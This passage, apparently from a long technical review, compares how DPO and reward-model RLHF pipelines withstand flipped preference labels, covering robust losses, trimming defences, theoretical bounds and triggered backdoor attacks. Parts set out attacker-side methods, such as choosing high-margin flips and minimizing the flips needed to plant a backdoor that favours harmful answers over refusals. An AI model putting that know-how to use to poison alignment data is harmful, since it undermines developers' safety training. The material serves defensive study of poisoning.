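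*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) helps explain the steep drop near 50 percent. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ and a loss corrected for it, the paper's bound requires about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons to reach the same policy quality as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10 percent, 6 times at 30 percent and 100 times at 45 percent. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, but the reason is general. Training relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, and that majority becomes very small as the flip rate approaches 50 percent.

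Raising β had weakened triggered attacks on Llama 2, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did not protect models from accidental errors and sometimes lowered the win rate. Discarding pairs with similar scores helped when errors fell mostly on such pairs, but not when flips were random, because random flips were just as common among the remaining pairs. Gao and colleagues expected their findings to extend to PPO but tested only DPO.

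### Both pipelines with 40 percent of the labels flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues ran both pipelines. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons with 40 percent of the labels flipped at random. The sentiment classifier that had supplied the correct labels also scored the results. The table gives average scores, including those for two modified losses that they tried in both pipelines.

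| Labels and loss | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, noise-corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

PPO lost about twice as much as DPO. The spread of the scores is consistent with nearly every review scoring close to 0 or 1, which would mean that roughly 12 percent of DPO's reviews and 22 percent of PPO's had the wrong tone.

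This is the opposite of what the usual claim about poisoning would suggest, but it is weak evidence that PPO is the more fragile method. Within one run, DPO's score recovered from 0.72 at step 400, which was below PPO's final score, to 0.88 by step 600. That change is larger than the 0.10 gap between the pipelines. The model and task also differ greatly from the safety training of a current model. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that DPO is weaker whenever labels are wrong. The later studies of random flips described below compare only versions of DPO and do not include PPO.

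### Three ways to change the loss

To compare the modified losses, let $m$ be the margin in favour of the response that the label prefers, and let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss. Reversing the label changes the loss to $\ell(-m)$, which equals $\ell(m) + m$.

*Conservative DPO*, a form of label smoothing that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, treats every label as though it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

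$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m.$$

The extra term penalizes large margins, which limits the effect of each label, whether right or wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening the margin throughout training.

Chowdhury and colleagues showed that this loss is biased: averaged over random flips, it differs from the loss that clean labels would have given. Their *noise-corrected* loss subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

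$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Suppose the policy favours the honest answer by a margin of 2 and 10 percent of labels are wrong. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. With the correction, these become −0.12 and 2.38. Over nine correct labels and one flipped label, the corrected loss averages 0.13, exactly the loss on clean data, while the ordinary loss averages 0.33.

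The correction thus makes training push harder on every comparison, including the flipped ones. This works because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the added push in the right direction outweighs the added push in the wrong one. The correction also assumes the developer knows the flip rate. When the rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. On Anthropic's data, with an assumed rate of 10 percent, the corrected loss raised Llama 2 7B's win rate 51.2 percent above the SFT model's, compared with 45.8 percent for ordinary DPO and 39.2 percent for conservative DPO.

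*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) takes a different approach, called distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO). Distributionally robust methods usually prepare for the worst case among datasets similar to the observed one. Yang and colleagues point out, however, that the Dr. DPO loss gives less weight to comparisons with high loss, since a label that is very unlikely under the policy may well be wrong. At the setting they used, a comparison with a margin of −2 counts about one-seventh as much as one with a margin of 2. Correct labels on difficult comparisons also lose weight.

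### Random and selected flips at 10 to 40 percent

The noise-corrected loss assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is false when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Jian and Yang (October 2026) tested this case in *TPO*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on comparisons between short emotional texts and flipped between 10 and 40 percent of the labels, either at random or starting with the pairs that had the largest margins under a reward model. They then measured how often the trained model ranked clean test comparisons correctly.

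TPO is a broader method for handling data that differs between training and use, but for this test Jian and Yang switched off everything except its treatment of labels. The resulting loss is nearly the same as conservative DPO's. It adds the same penalty on the margin, but only when the margin is positive, so a comparison that the policy ranks against its label gets the ordinary DPO loss.

Accuracy fell for every method as the share of flipped labels rose. The noise-corrected loss did best against random flips. On those flips, TPO was generally better than ordinary DPO and close to Dr. DPO. Against flips selected by margin, Dr. DPO did well at lower flip rates and TPO did best at higher rates. Jian and Yang attribute this to the penalty on large margins, which keeps the policy from becoming overconfident.

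The test somewhat disadvantaged the noise-corrected loss because Jian and Yang limited its assumed flip rate to 1, 10 or 20 percent, which was too low in every run with 25 percent or more of the labels flipped. They also tuned all the robust methods on clean validation data, which a developer with a poisoned dataset may not have. They left out conservative DPO, so the results do not show whether TPO's small change to it matters.

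The robust losses were also less accurate than ordinary DPO when the labels were clean. In a separate experiment by Jian and Yang, Dr. DPO ranked 84.2 percent of test comparisons correctly with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 88.8 percent for ordinary DPO. With a small Qwen model, Dr. DPO scored 84.8 percent, ordinary DPO 86.9 percent, and TPO's label component alone 85.6 percent.

### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

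Also in October, Yang and colleagues designed a defence against deliberate flips. It relies on the fact that a flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount in log-linear policies, which are a simple class of policies. The size of that shift, which they call the comparison's impact, depends on how much the two responses differ in the features the policy uses. Swapping the label doesn't change the impact, so a developer can compute it from data that an attacker has already altered.

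Their *Trim-K* method removes the K comparisons with the highest impact, whether or not anything looks wrong with them. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps them but reduces their weight. If the attacker has flipped at most K of the N comparisons, the gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

$$B + \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K},$$

where $B$ is the error from discarding K comparisons and $\delta$ is the highest impact among those that remain. Yang and colleagues turn this into a limit on how far the policy can end up from the clean one, however long training runs. The limit holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, provided that training stays within a bounded distance of the reference policy.

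This doesn't guarantee that trimming is better than doing nothing. K flips can shift ordinary DPO's average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest impacts divided by N. Yang and colleagues' general upper limit for Trim-K contains this quantity plus two further terms. Trimming therefore helps only if discarding the comparisons does less damage in practice than the worst case allows, and that has to be tested by experiment.

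Their main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and a linear policy that scored responses from fixed text features. They flipped 48,000 labels, or 30 percent, in three ways: at random, in order of impact, or in a combination that pushed the policy towards one the attacker chose. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learned from clean labels, so lower is better. The "extra penalty" is an added loss term that discourages moving the policy's parameters away from their starting values. WDPO is another distributionally robust method, designed for shifts in the data rather than flips.

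| Method | No flips | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO, extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
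| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The noise-corrected loss was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Under targeted flips, it left the policy almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did. A developer who prepares for accidental errors can therefore make a deliberate attack much more effective. Dr. DPO failed in the same way. Yang and colleagues suggest that once the policy has fitted the attacker's labels, the honest comparisons that contradict them have higher loss and so receive less weight.

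Trim-K did best against an attacker who flipped exactly the comparisons Trim-K removes. The targeted attack overlapped with the removed set by only 42 percent, and there trimming alone was worse than no defence. The extra penalty accounted for most of the improvement in that column, and trimming for a smaller part. WDPO had the lowest divergence against the targeted attack, but it was about equally far from the clean policy whatever the labels were.

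The zeros in the "no flips" column apply when the developer knows there has been no attack and sets K to zero. If the developer expects 48,000 flips and there are none, Trim-K discards 30 percent of a clean dataset and the divergence is 0.018. For Soft-Trim-K it is 0.007. Both are smaller than the divergence caused by random flips, though divergence from the clean policy does not directly measure answer quality.

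Smaller attacks are more relevant to the dispute over DPO and PPO, and the defences did worse against them. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. With 5 percent of the labels flipped, every version with the extra penalty was at least twice as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO. Trimming without the penalty made little difference or made the result slightly worse. With 20 or 30 percent flipped, the penalized versions clearly beat undefended DPO, but the penalty alone did nearly as well as the penalty with trimming.

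Choosing K was also difficult. Under a 20 percent attack on Anthropic's data, setting K to 32 percent met the guarantee's condition, but trimming without the penalty then raised the divergence from 0.082 to 0.110.

### The triggered case

All of these studies tested flips on unaltered prompts, so none shows that a modified loss makes DPO as resistant to triggered flips as PPO was in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments with clean SFT data.

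There is reason to doubt that these methods would carry over to backdoor attacks, because all the losses rely in some way on honest labels to contradict the false ones, and there are none on prompts that contain the trigger. Conservative DPO would still limit the margin in favour of the harmful response, to 2.2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. But with β at 0.1, a margin of 2.2 means that the odds of the harmful response over the refusal have grown by a factor of $e^{22}$, or more than three billion, which is more than enough for a backdoor. The noise-corrected loss would push towards the harmful response harder than ordinary DPO. Dr. DPO might slow the attack at first, while the flipped labels still have high loss, but would give them more weight once the policy had learned what the trigger means.

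Trimming could remove some flips that an attacker selected for their large margins, if those comparisons also have high impact. It has no such advantage against random flips, so a developer who discarded 5 percent of the dataset would remove only about 5 percent of the poisoned comparisons. This would hardly lower the 2 percent poisoning rate that was enough for complete success against DPO on Qwen3 1.7B.

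## What the mathematics says about each pipeline

Nobody can calculate in advance what one flipped label will do to a real language model, because training changes billions of interacting parameters. Theorists study a simpler policy, where they can calculate the effect of a flip exactly. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed list of numerical features, $\psi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. In a *log-linear policy*, the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y))$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights. A *linear reward model* gives the response a score of $\omega\cdot\psi(x,y)$, with its own weights $\omega$. Freezing a language model and training only a new last layer would produce something similar.

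This simplification leaves out two things that mattered a lot in the experiments. The theorists do not model triggers, and when they analyse the two-step pipeline, they assume that the second step finds the best policy for any reward model it is given.

### What one flip does to DPO

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues analyse flips under log-linear DPO. They assume that the attacker knows the features and changes only labels, and that no feature vector has a length above 1. They also add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ contains the reference policy's weights. The penalty guarantees a single best policy for any set of labels. It is separate from β, and ordinary DPO doesn't have it.

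Let $\Delta\psi$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. DPO's margin is then

$$m=\beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

An unflipped label moves the weights in the direction of $\Delta\psi$ with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. This strength is small when the margin $m$ is large, because the policy has little left to learn from that comparison. Flipping the label reverses the direction and changes the strength to $\beta\,\sigma(m)$.

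Suppose the policy favours the honest answer by a margin of 3. The comparison has a weight of $\sigma(-3)=0.047$ before the flip and a weight of $\sigma(3)=0.953$ in the opposite direction after it, so the total change is $0.047+0.953=1$. The total is 1 for any margin $m$ because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$. A flip therefore changes the comparison's gradient by exactly $\beta\,\Delta\psi$, whatever the policy has learned so far.

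This result helps explain why choosing flips by margin works. The component of $\beta\,\Delta\psi$ along the direction in which clean training moved the weights is proportional to $\beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, which is the margin. For a given number of flips, those with the largest margins therefore counteract clean training most directly. This suits an attacker who wants to undo safety training. An attacker with a different target would need flips that move the weights towards that target, and these may have ordinary margins.

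In a neural network, the features change during training. Yang and colleagues show that the shift is then β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The formula is exact at any one moment, but its value changes as the policy does, so an attacker can no longer add up the effects of several flips in advance. Adding a trigger changes the prompt and hence the features, so the result applies only if one compares the flipped label with an honest label on the *same triggered prompt*.

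### How many flips a target needs

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular policy with weights $\theta^\dagger$. Unless this is the policy that clean training would have produced anyway, the clean data would still move the weights away from it. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target, which measures how strongly and in what direction the clean data resists it. For training to stop at the target, the shifts from the flipped comparisons have to cancel $g^\dagger$. No feature list is longer than 1, so $\Delta\psi$ is at most 2 long and each flip can cancel at most $2\beta$. The number of flips is therefore at least

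$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}.$$

If the attacker accepts a policy at which a gradient of length ε remains, the minimum falls to $(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$. A weaker penalty (smaller β) would make an attack harder if $g^\dagger$ stayed fixed, but $g^\dagger$ also changes with β. The formula therefore does not necessarily contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues, who found that a weaker penalty made attacks on Llama 2 easier.

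Suppose 1,000 honest comparisons all have the same $\Delta\psi$, and an attacker wants a margin of 1 in favour of the wrong answer. At that target, each honest comparison has a weight of $\sigma(1)=0.731$. Ignoring λ, the attacker must cancel $731\,\beta\,\Delta\psi$, which takes 731 flips. The earlier formula for untriggered attacks gives the same answer, since flipping 73.1 percent of the labels produces a best-fitting margin of −1.

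The general bound gives 731 only if $\Delta\psi$ has the maximum length of 2. If its length is 0.5, the bound gives 183, a quarter of the true number. The bound is a safe minimum but can be far too low as an estimate.

The bound also treats every flip as if it pointed in exactly the right direction. A second result from Yang and colleagues accounts for direction. Let $B$ be the length of the largest shift that any single flip can cause, and let $\mu$ be the similarity of the two most similar shifts, from 0 for shifts at right angles to 1 for shifts along the same line. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

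$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

If the attacker needs a total shift of $20B$, 20 flips could be enough when their shifts all point the same way, but at least 400 would be needed if the shifts were at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues measured a $\mu$ of 0.807 in a random subset of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and 0.263 in a subset of the same size that they selected for low similarity. The same total shift would take at least 23 flips in the random subset and at least 38 in the low-similarity subset.

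This is one reason why a narrow goal can require few flipped labels. The effects of flips add up when many comparisons concern the same subject and differ in the same way, but much of the effect is lost when the flips contradict unrelated preferences.

The attacker can only relabel existing comparisons, so some targets are impossible to reach no matter how many labels they flip. A target near the clean policy usually has a small $g^\dagger$, but there may still be no set of flips that cancels it. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

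### The same result for reward models

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues repeat the calculation for the first step of the reward-model pipeline. Flipping a label changes the gradient of a linear reward model's loss by $\Delta\psi$, and, as in DPO, this change doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The constant shift is therefore no reason to think DPO is more vulnerable.

The factor of β is only a difference in units. For a linear reward model with weights $\omega$, the exact solution of the second step is a log-linear policy with weights

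$$\theta=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\omega}{\beta}.$$

Substituting this into DPO's margin gives $\omega\cdot\Delta\psi$, which is the reward model's margin, so each comparison has the same loss in both pipelines. If the pipelines use the same features and neither has the extra λ penalty, an attacker needs the same flips to reach a given policy in either one. This is a special case of a result by Swamy and colleagues, who proved that the two pipelines share an ideal optimum.

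The explanation of margin selection also applies to reward models. Flipping the comparisons with the largest reward gap works most directly against what a linear reward model has learned. So this algebra cannot explain why selected flips did so much more than random ones under DPO, while Rando and Tramèr saw little benefit from them with PPO.

Yang and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees extend to the final policy in the two-step pipeline. A separate training stage then uses the corrupted reward model, and the outcome depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the penalty and the range of policies available. Their experiments also use only the simple model, with features taken from a small frozen language model.

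### The smallest set of flips with the same effect

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked whether an attacker who already has a set of flips that produces the desired policy needs all of them, and if not, how many are necessary.

The main analysis assumes a linear reward model with fixed features, an attacker who knows those features, and exact training at both steps. It treats the best policies under DPO and the two-step pipeline as the same, so the theoretical results are the same for both. It also assumes the attacker can set the probability of each label to any value between 0 and 1. This is nearly realistic when many annotators label each comparison, but with only one annotator the probability can only be 0 or 1.

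Let $q_O$ be the list of honest label probabilities, $q_A$ the list under the attacker's original plan, and $\zeta$ the changes that a cheaper plan would make. The matrix $\Phi$ has one column for each comparison, containing the feature difference between its two responses. The cheapest plan solves

$$\min_\zeta \|\zeta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(q_A-q_O),\qquad -q_O\le\zeta\le 1-q_O.$$

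The problem is to minimize the total change in the labels under two conditions. The first ensures that the new plan produces the same reward model as the old one, and the second keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

The first condition also follows from the constant shift. Each label contributes a fixed multiple of its comparison's feature difference to the gradient, so the labels affect the trained reward model only through the sum of these contributions. Two sets of flips that change this sum by the same amount produce exactly the same model.

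For example, suppose there is only one feature. Ten comparisons have a feature difference of 0.1 and an eleventh has a difference of 1. Flipping the first ten labels changes the sum by 1, and so does flipping only the eleventh, so the attacker can get the same reward model with one flip instead of ten.

Kusaka and colleagues derived limits on the possible saving. They split the planned label changes into a part that affects the reward model and a part that cancels out. If $v$ is the part that has an effect, the cheapest plan costs at least

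$$\frac{\sum_i v_i^2}{\max_i |v_i|}.$$

In the example this is exactly one flip, so the bound is tight. The upper bound is less helpful. In favourable cases it equals the sum of the absolute values of $v$, which may be much lower than the original cost. But if every comparison has a single label, so that all the probabilities are 0 or 1, it usually doesn't guarantee any reduction.

The number of labels an attacker must flip depends mainly on how many comparisons there are per feature. For a reward model with 4,096 features, the attacker has only 4,096 sums to match, and with 160,800 comparisons there are many ways to match them. More features mean more sums to match. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if one set of features contains all the information in another, reaching the same target reward takes at least as many flips with the first set. In tests on synthetic data, attackers could save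 flips once there were about five comparisons per feature.

They then checked whether this held when DPO trained the whole model, including its features. They started with the flips that Wang and colleagues' selection method would choose to lengthen a model's answers, at a 5 percent poisoning rate, and used the model's features from before training to look for a smaller set. The length columns show how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

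| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Length increase, original flips | Length increase, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
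| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving rises steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features, there was no saving. But the attack also became weaker on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's full dataset. On Phi-3.5-mini, it lost half its effect while the saving was less than a third, so some of the saving came from doing less damage. At best, the attacker's rate fell from 5 to about 3.5 percent, a much smaller saving than the fourfold to eightfold reduction Pathmanathan and colleagues got by selecting triggered flips.

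The table also allows a rough comparison with PPO. Under PPO, Wang and colleagues' selected flips made answers 37 percent longer on average. Under DPO, flips chosen by the same method at the same poisoning rate made answers 25 to 44 percent longer on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is also a public dataset labelled for safety. The models and training settings differed, but these results don't suggest that DPO was much easier to attack. There is no PPO result to compare with the larger increases on Anthropic's data.

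When training can also change the features, the theory is much less precise. Kusaka and colleagues consider a worst case in which training rearranges the features so that the attacker has to match only one sum instead of thousands. The attack could then require very few flipped labels, but several reward models would fit the labels equally well, and training might not find the one the attacker wanted. Kusaka and colleagues call this bound conservative and expect real attacks to require more flips.

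The result about features could matter when the reward model is a much smaller network than the policy, as it was for InstructGPT. A smaller network usually has fewer features, so under the theory it might take fewer flipped labels to corrupt such a reward model than to corrupt the large policy under DPO. But the proof requires the larger network's features to include all of the smaller one's, and nobody has tested the prediction on the two pipelines.

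### Limits on the damage in both pipelines

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, take the developer's side and study how much a given share of false labels can reduce performance. For the two-step pipeline, they assume that the true reward is linear, and for DPO, that the SFT policy and the best policy are both log-linear. An adversary may inspect the whole dataset and then choose the values of up to a share α of the labels, where α is at most one half. This corresponds to an untriggered attack with selected flips.

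Under these assumptions, both pipelines reduce to logistic regression, which estimates weights from yes-or-no outcomes. Here the outcomes are the labels and the inputs are the feature differences. False labels can therefore harm either pipeline only by making the estimated weights wrong.

In the simplest two-step pipeline, the policy always gives the response with the highest estimated score. Zhou and colleagues show how the error in the estimated weights limits the reward this policy can lose. If the estimated weights are a distance of 0.1 from the true ones, no score is off by more than 0.1, because no feature vector has a length greater than 1. The chosen response might be overrated by 0.1 and the best one underrated by 0.1, so the policy loses at most 0.2 in reward. A more cautious version judges policies by the lowest reward consistent with the data. The limit on its loss depends on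 how well the comparisons cover the kinds of response a good policy would give.

For DPO with labels flipped at random at a known rate, Zhou and colleagues proved a tighter upper bound on the error than Chowdhury and colleagues had. The older bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n^{1/4}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, while the new one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as with clean labels. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the new bound but reduces the old one by only 29 percent. More data helps because random flips average out, but it would not remove the bias from an adversary who keeps flipping the same share of labels in the same direction.

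Zhou and colleagues' main finding is that when a developer reverses some labels at random to protect annotators' privacy, false labels do more damage if an adversary inserts them after this step than before it. Suppose the developer reverses a quarter of the labels. An honest majority of 100 to 0 shrinks to about 75 to 25, a lead of 50. If the adversary then flips one label, the lead falls by 2. If the adversary flips the label first, the privacy step sometimes reverses it back, so the lead falls by only 1 on average. Zhou and colleagues also observed the difference in experiments with GPT-2-large.

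The two pipelines share the same estimation problem, so any difference in how many flipped labels they can withstand has to come from their features or from what happens after they fit the labels. The mathematics here does not show which pipeline can withstand more.

### A theorem that favours DPO

Nika and colleagues compared the pipelines directly and found that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to the reward-model pipeline as the attacker's target policy moves farther from the reference policy, which is the opposite of the usual claim.

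Their attacker adds new comparisons without changing existing ones. The attacker knows everything about the training and can find a pair of responses with any desired feature difference. The reward model is linear and the policies are log-linear. Both losses include a squared penalty of strength λ, which is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$ for the reward model and $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ for DPO. Yang and colleagues later used the same DPO penalty.

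Flipping a comparison removes an honest label and creates a false one, while adding a false comparison leaves the honest labels in place. In the earlier example with 1,000 identical comparisons, 731 flips produced a margin of 1 in favour of the wrong answer. An attacker who could only add false copies of the same comparison would need about 2,718 to get the same margin. But an attacker who writes new responses can choose more effective feature differences than the dataset contains. A minimum for one kind of attack is therefore not a minimum for the other, and Nika and colleagues leave label flips to future work.

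Their Theorem 6.1 combines two bounds. Let $D=\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|$ be the distance from the reference policy to the target, measured in the weights, and let $n$ be the number of clean comparisons. Ignoring a small tolerance and rounding, an attacker on DPO has to add *at least*

$$L=\frac{\lambda D^2}{0.278}-n$$

comparisons. For a single response to each prompt, an attacker on the two-step pipeline has to add *at most*

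$$U=\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2n\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.278},$$

where $\omega^\dagger$ are the reward weights that make the target policy optimal. The number of comparisons needed against DPO is then at least $L/U$ times the number needed against the two-step pipeline.

The logic is sound, but $L/U$ must be greater than 1 for the theorem to show that DPO is harder to attack. A ratio of 0.1 would guarantee only that DPO needs at least a tenth as many added comparisons as the other pipeline. Either pipeline could still need more, because the true number for DPO could be far above $L$ and the true number for the other pipeline far below $U$.

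The origin of $L$ shows how much depends on λ. When DPO training has finished, the penalty's pull towards the reference policy exactly balances the effect of all the comparisons. Multiplying both sides of that balance by $\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ gives

$$\lambda D^2=\sum_i \frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of comparison $i$. No term in the sum can exceed 0.278, the value it has when the margin is about 1.28. To hold the policy at a distance $D$, the dataset therefore has to contain at least $\lambda D^2/0.278$ comparisons in total. Nika and colleagues then make the assumption most favourable to the attacker, that all $n$ clean comparisons already help the attack, and subtract them.

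With λ = 1 and 42,537 clean comparisons, $L$ is positive only if $D$ exceeds about 109. Below that distance, the theorem gives a negative minimum, which rules nothing out. The threshold rises to about 1,090 with λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, so the theorem provides no information about it.

Nika and colleagues note that the bound is uninformative when the target is too close to the reference policy or the clean dataset is too large. They consider this a mild restriction, since attackers often want something very different from the reference policy. But the balance equation applies to every dataset, clean or poisoned. With λ = 1, training on 42,537 comparisons cannot move the weights farther than about 109 from the reference policy, whatever their labels. The bound is therefore informative only for targets that an attacker could not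 reach by flipping labels alone, so the theorem does not show how many flips either pipeline can withstand.

Even for added comparisons, $L/U$ stays small over a wide range. If both pipelines use the same features, the reward weights that make the target policy optimal are $\omega^\dagger=\beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, so their length is $\beta D$. With β = 0.1, λ = 1 and the same 42,537 comparisons, the ratio is about 0.12 at $D$ = 1,000 and reaches 1 only at about $D$ = 8,600. With β = 1, it never reaches 1.

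A simpler case, with no clean data, shows where DPO's advantage comes from. Let λ be 1, β be 0.1 and $D$ be 10. The attacker then needs about 360 comparisons against DPO and at most 4 against the two-step pipeline. But λ penalizes movement of the policy's weights in DPO and of the reward model's weights in the two-step pipeline. To produce the same behaviour, the policy's weights have to move $1/\beta$ times as far as the reward model's, which is ten times as far here. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so DPO's is 100 times as strong. If the developer reduced DPO's λ by a factor of 100, both pipelines would have the same loss and the advantage would disappear. The theorem therefore shows the benefit of keeping the policy's weights close to their starting values, and gives no evidence that training without a reward model protects against poisoning.

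## Why DPO might need fewer flips

Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons between two responses to one prompt, A and B, and 80 of them favour A. The reference policy produces each response half the time. A reward model fits these labels best when it gives A an 80 percent chance of winning, which means scoring A higher than B by log(80/20), or 1.39. With β = 1, the exact solution of the second step then makes A four times as probable as B, so the policy produces A 80 percent of the time. DPO reaches the same policy directly, because its loss is lowest when its own margin is 1.39.

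An attacker flips ten of the labels that favoured A. The best-fitting margin falls to log(70/30), or 0.85, and both pipelines produce A 70 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, the flips reduce how often both produce A from 94.1 percent to 84.5 percent.

DPO and the reward-model pipeline need the same number of flips in this example, so any real difference must come from something the example leaves out. In the example, the reference policy already produces both responses often, training reaches the exact optimum, both pipelines use the same β, and the attacker cannot choose which labels to flip. None of the actual experiments met all of these conditions.

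### Direct contact between label and policy

One explanation is that DPO trains the policy directly on each label, so a flipped comparison raises the probability of the harmful response relative to the refusal. In the two-step pipeline, only the reward model trains on the flipped label. Pathmanathan and colleagues favour a version of this explanation. They attribute DPO's weakness to its supervised training and suspect that two levels of learning protect PPO.

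But the gradient identity for linear models shows that a flip affects the reward model's loss in the same way as DPO's. In the example, ten flips reduced both margins from 1.39 to 0.85. Training the policy directly on the labels therefore makes a difference only if the pipeline's second step, training the policy against the reward model, loses part of what the reward model has learned.

Swamy and colleagues point out that passing preferences through a reward model can lose information but not add it, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any either. But the strongest results on honest labels still tend to come from reward-model pipelines. If the reward model discarded much of the information in the labels, these pipelines should do badly on honest labels too. Explaining why DPO might need fewer flips therefore requires a reason why the pipeline would lose information from the attacker's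 labels in particular.

A simple experiment could test whether DPO is vulnerable because it trains directly on the false labels. A researcher would fit a reward model to the poisoned comparisons, use it to relabel them, and then run DPO on the new labels. The responses, the loss and β would stay the same, and the only change would be that the policy learns from the reward model's labels instead of the original ones. If the backdoor survived, training directly on the false labels would not explain DPO's vulnerability.

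### Smoothing by the reward model

A reward model might also protect the policy from a few flipped labels by failing to learn them. It has to fit tens of thousands of comparisons with one scoring function, and a short training run may end before it learns rare exceptions.

The evidence on triggered flips mostly goes against the idea that DPO needs fewer flips. At a poisoning rate of just 0.5 percent, Rando and Tramèr's reward models ranked more than half of the triggered pairs incorrectly. Random flips at the same rate had no visible effect on the answers of Pathmanathan and colleagues' DPO models. These results don't prove that reward models learn a trigger from fewer flips, because ranking pairs and writing answers are different tests, but they make it hard to argue that the reward model is the part of the pipeline that resists flips.

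Research on honest labels also suggests that reward models learn simple rules from *less* data than DPO needs. Shi and colleagues trace the difference to what each model has to learn. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one word at a time, so at each word it has to take account of how good the likely continuations are. That depends on the reference policy's habits as well as on the reward. In their notation, the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of the next word by $\exp(q^*/\beta)$, where, for every word except the last,

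$$q^*(\text{word}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{next word}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\big(q^*(\text{next word})/\beta\big).$$

At the last word, $q^*$ equals the reward. A reward that depends on only a few features can therefore become a complicated target for the policy.

Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained one copy with DPO and another with an added scoring layer, using the same training settings, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The scoring model did better than the DPO model when data was scarce, on both overall quality and safety labels.

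A triggered attack follows a very simple rule, which is to reverse the usual preference when the trigger is present. If Shi and colleagues' result extends to such rules, a reward model should learn this one from fewer flips than DPO does. The two-step pipeline would then be more vulnerable than DPO, unless its second step offset the difference.

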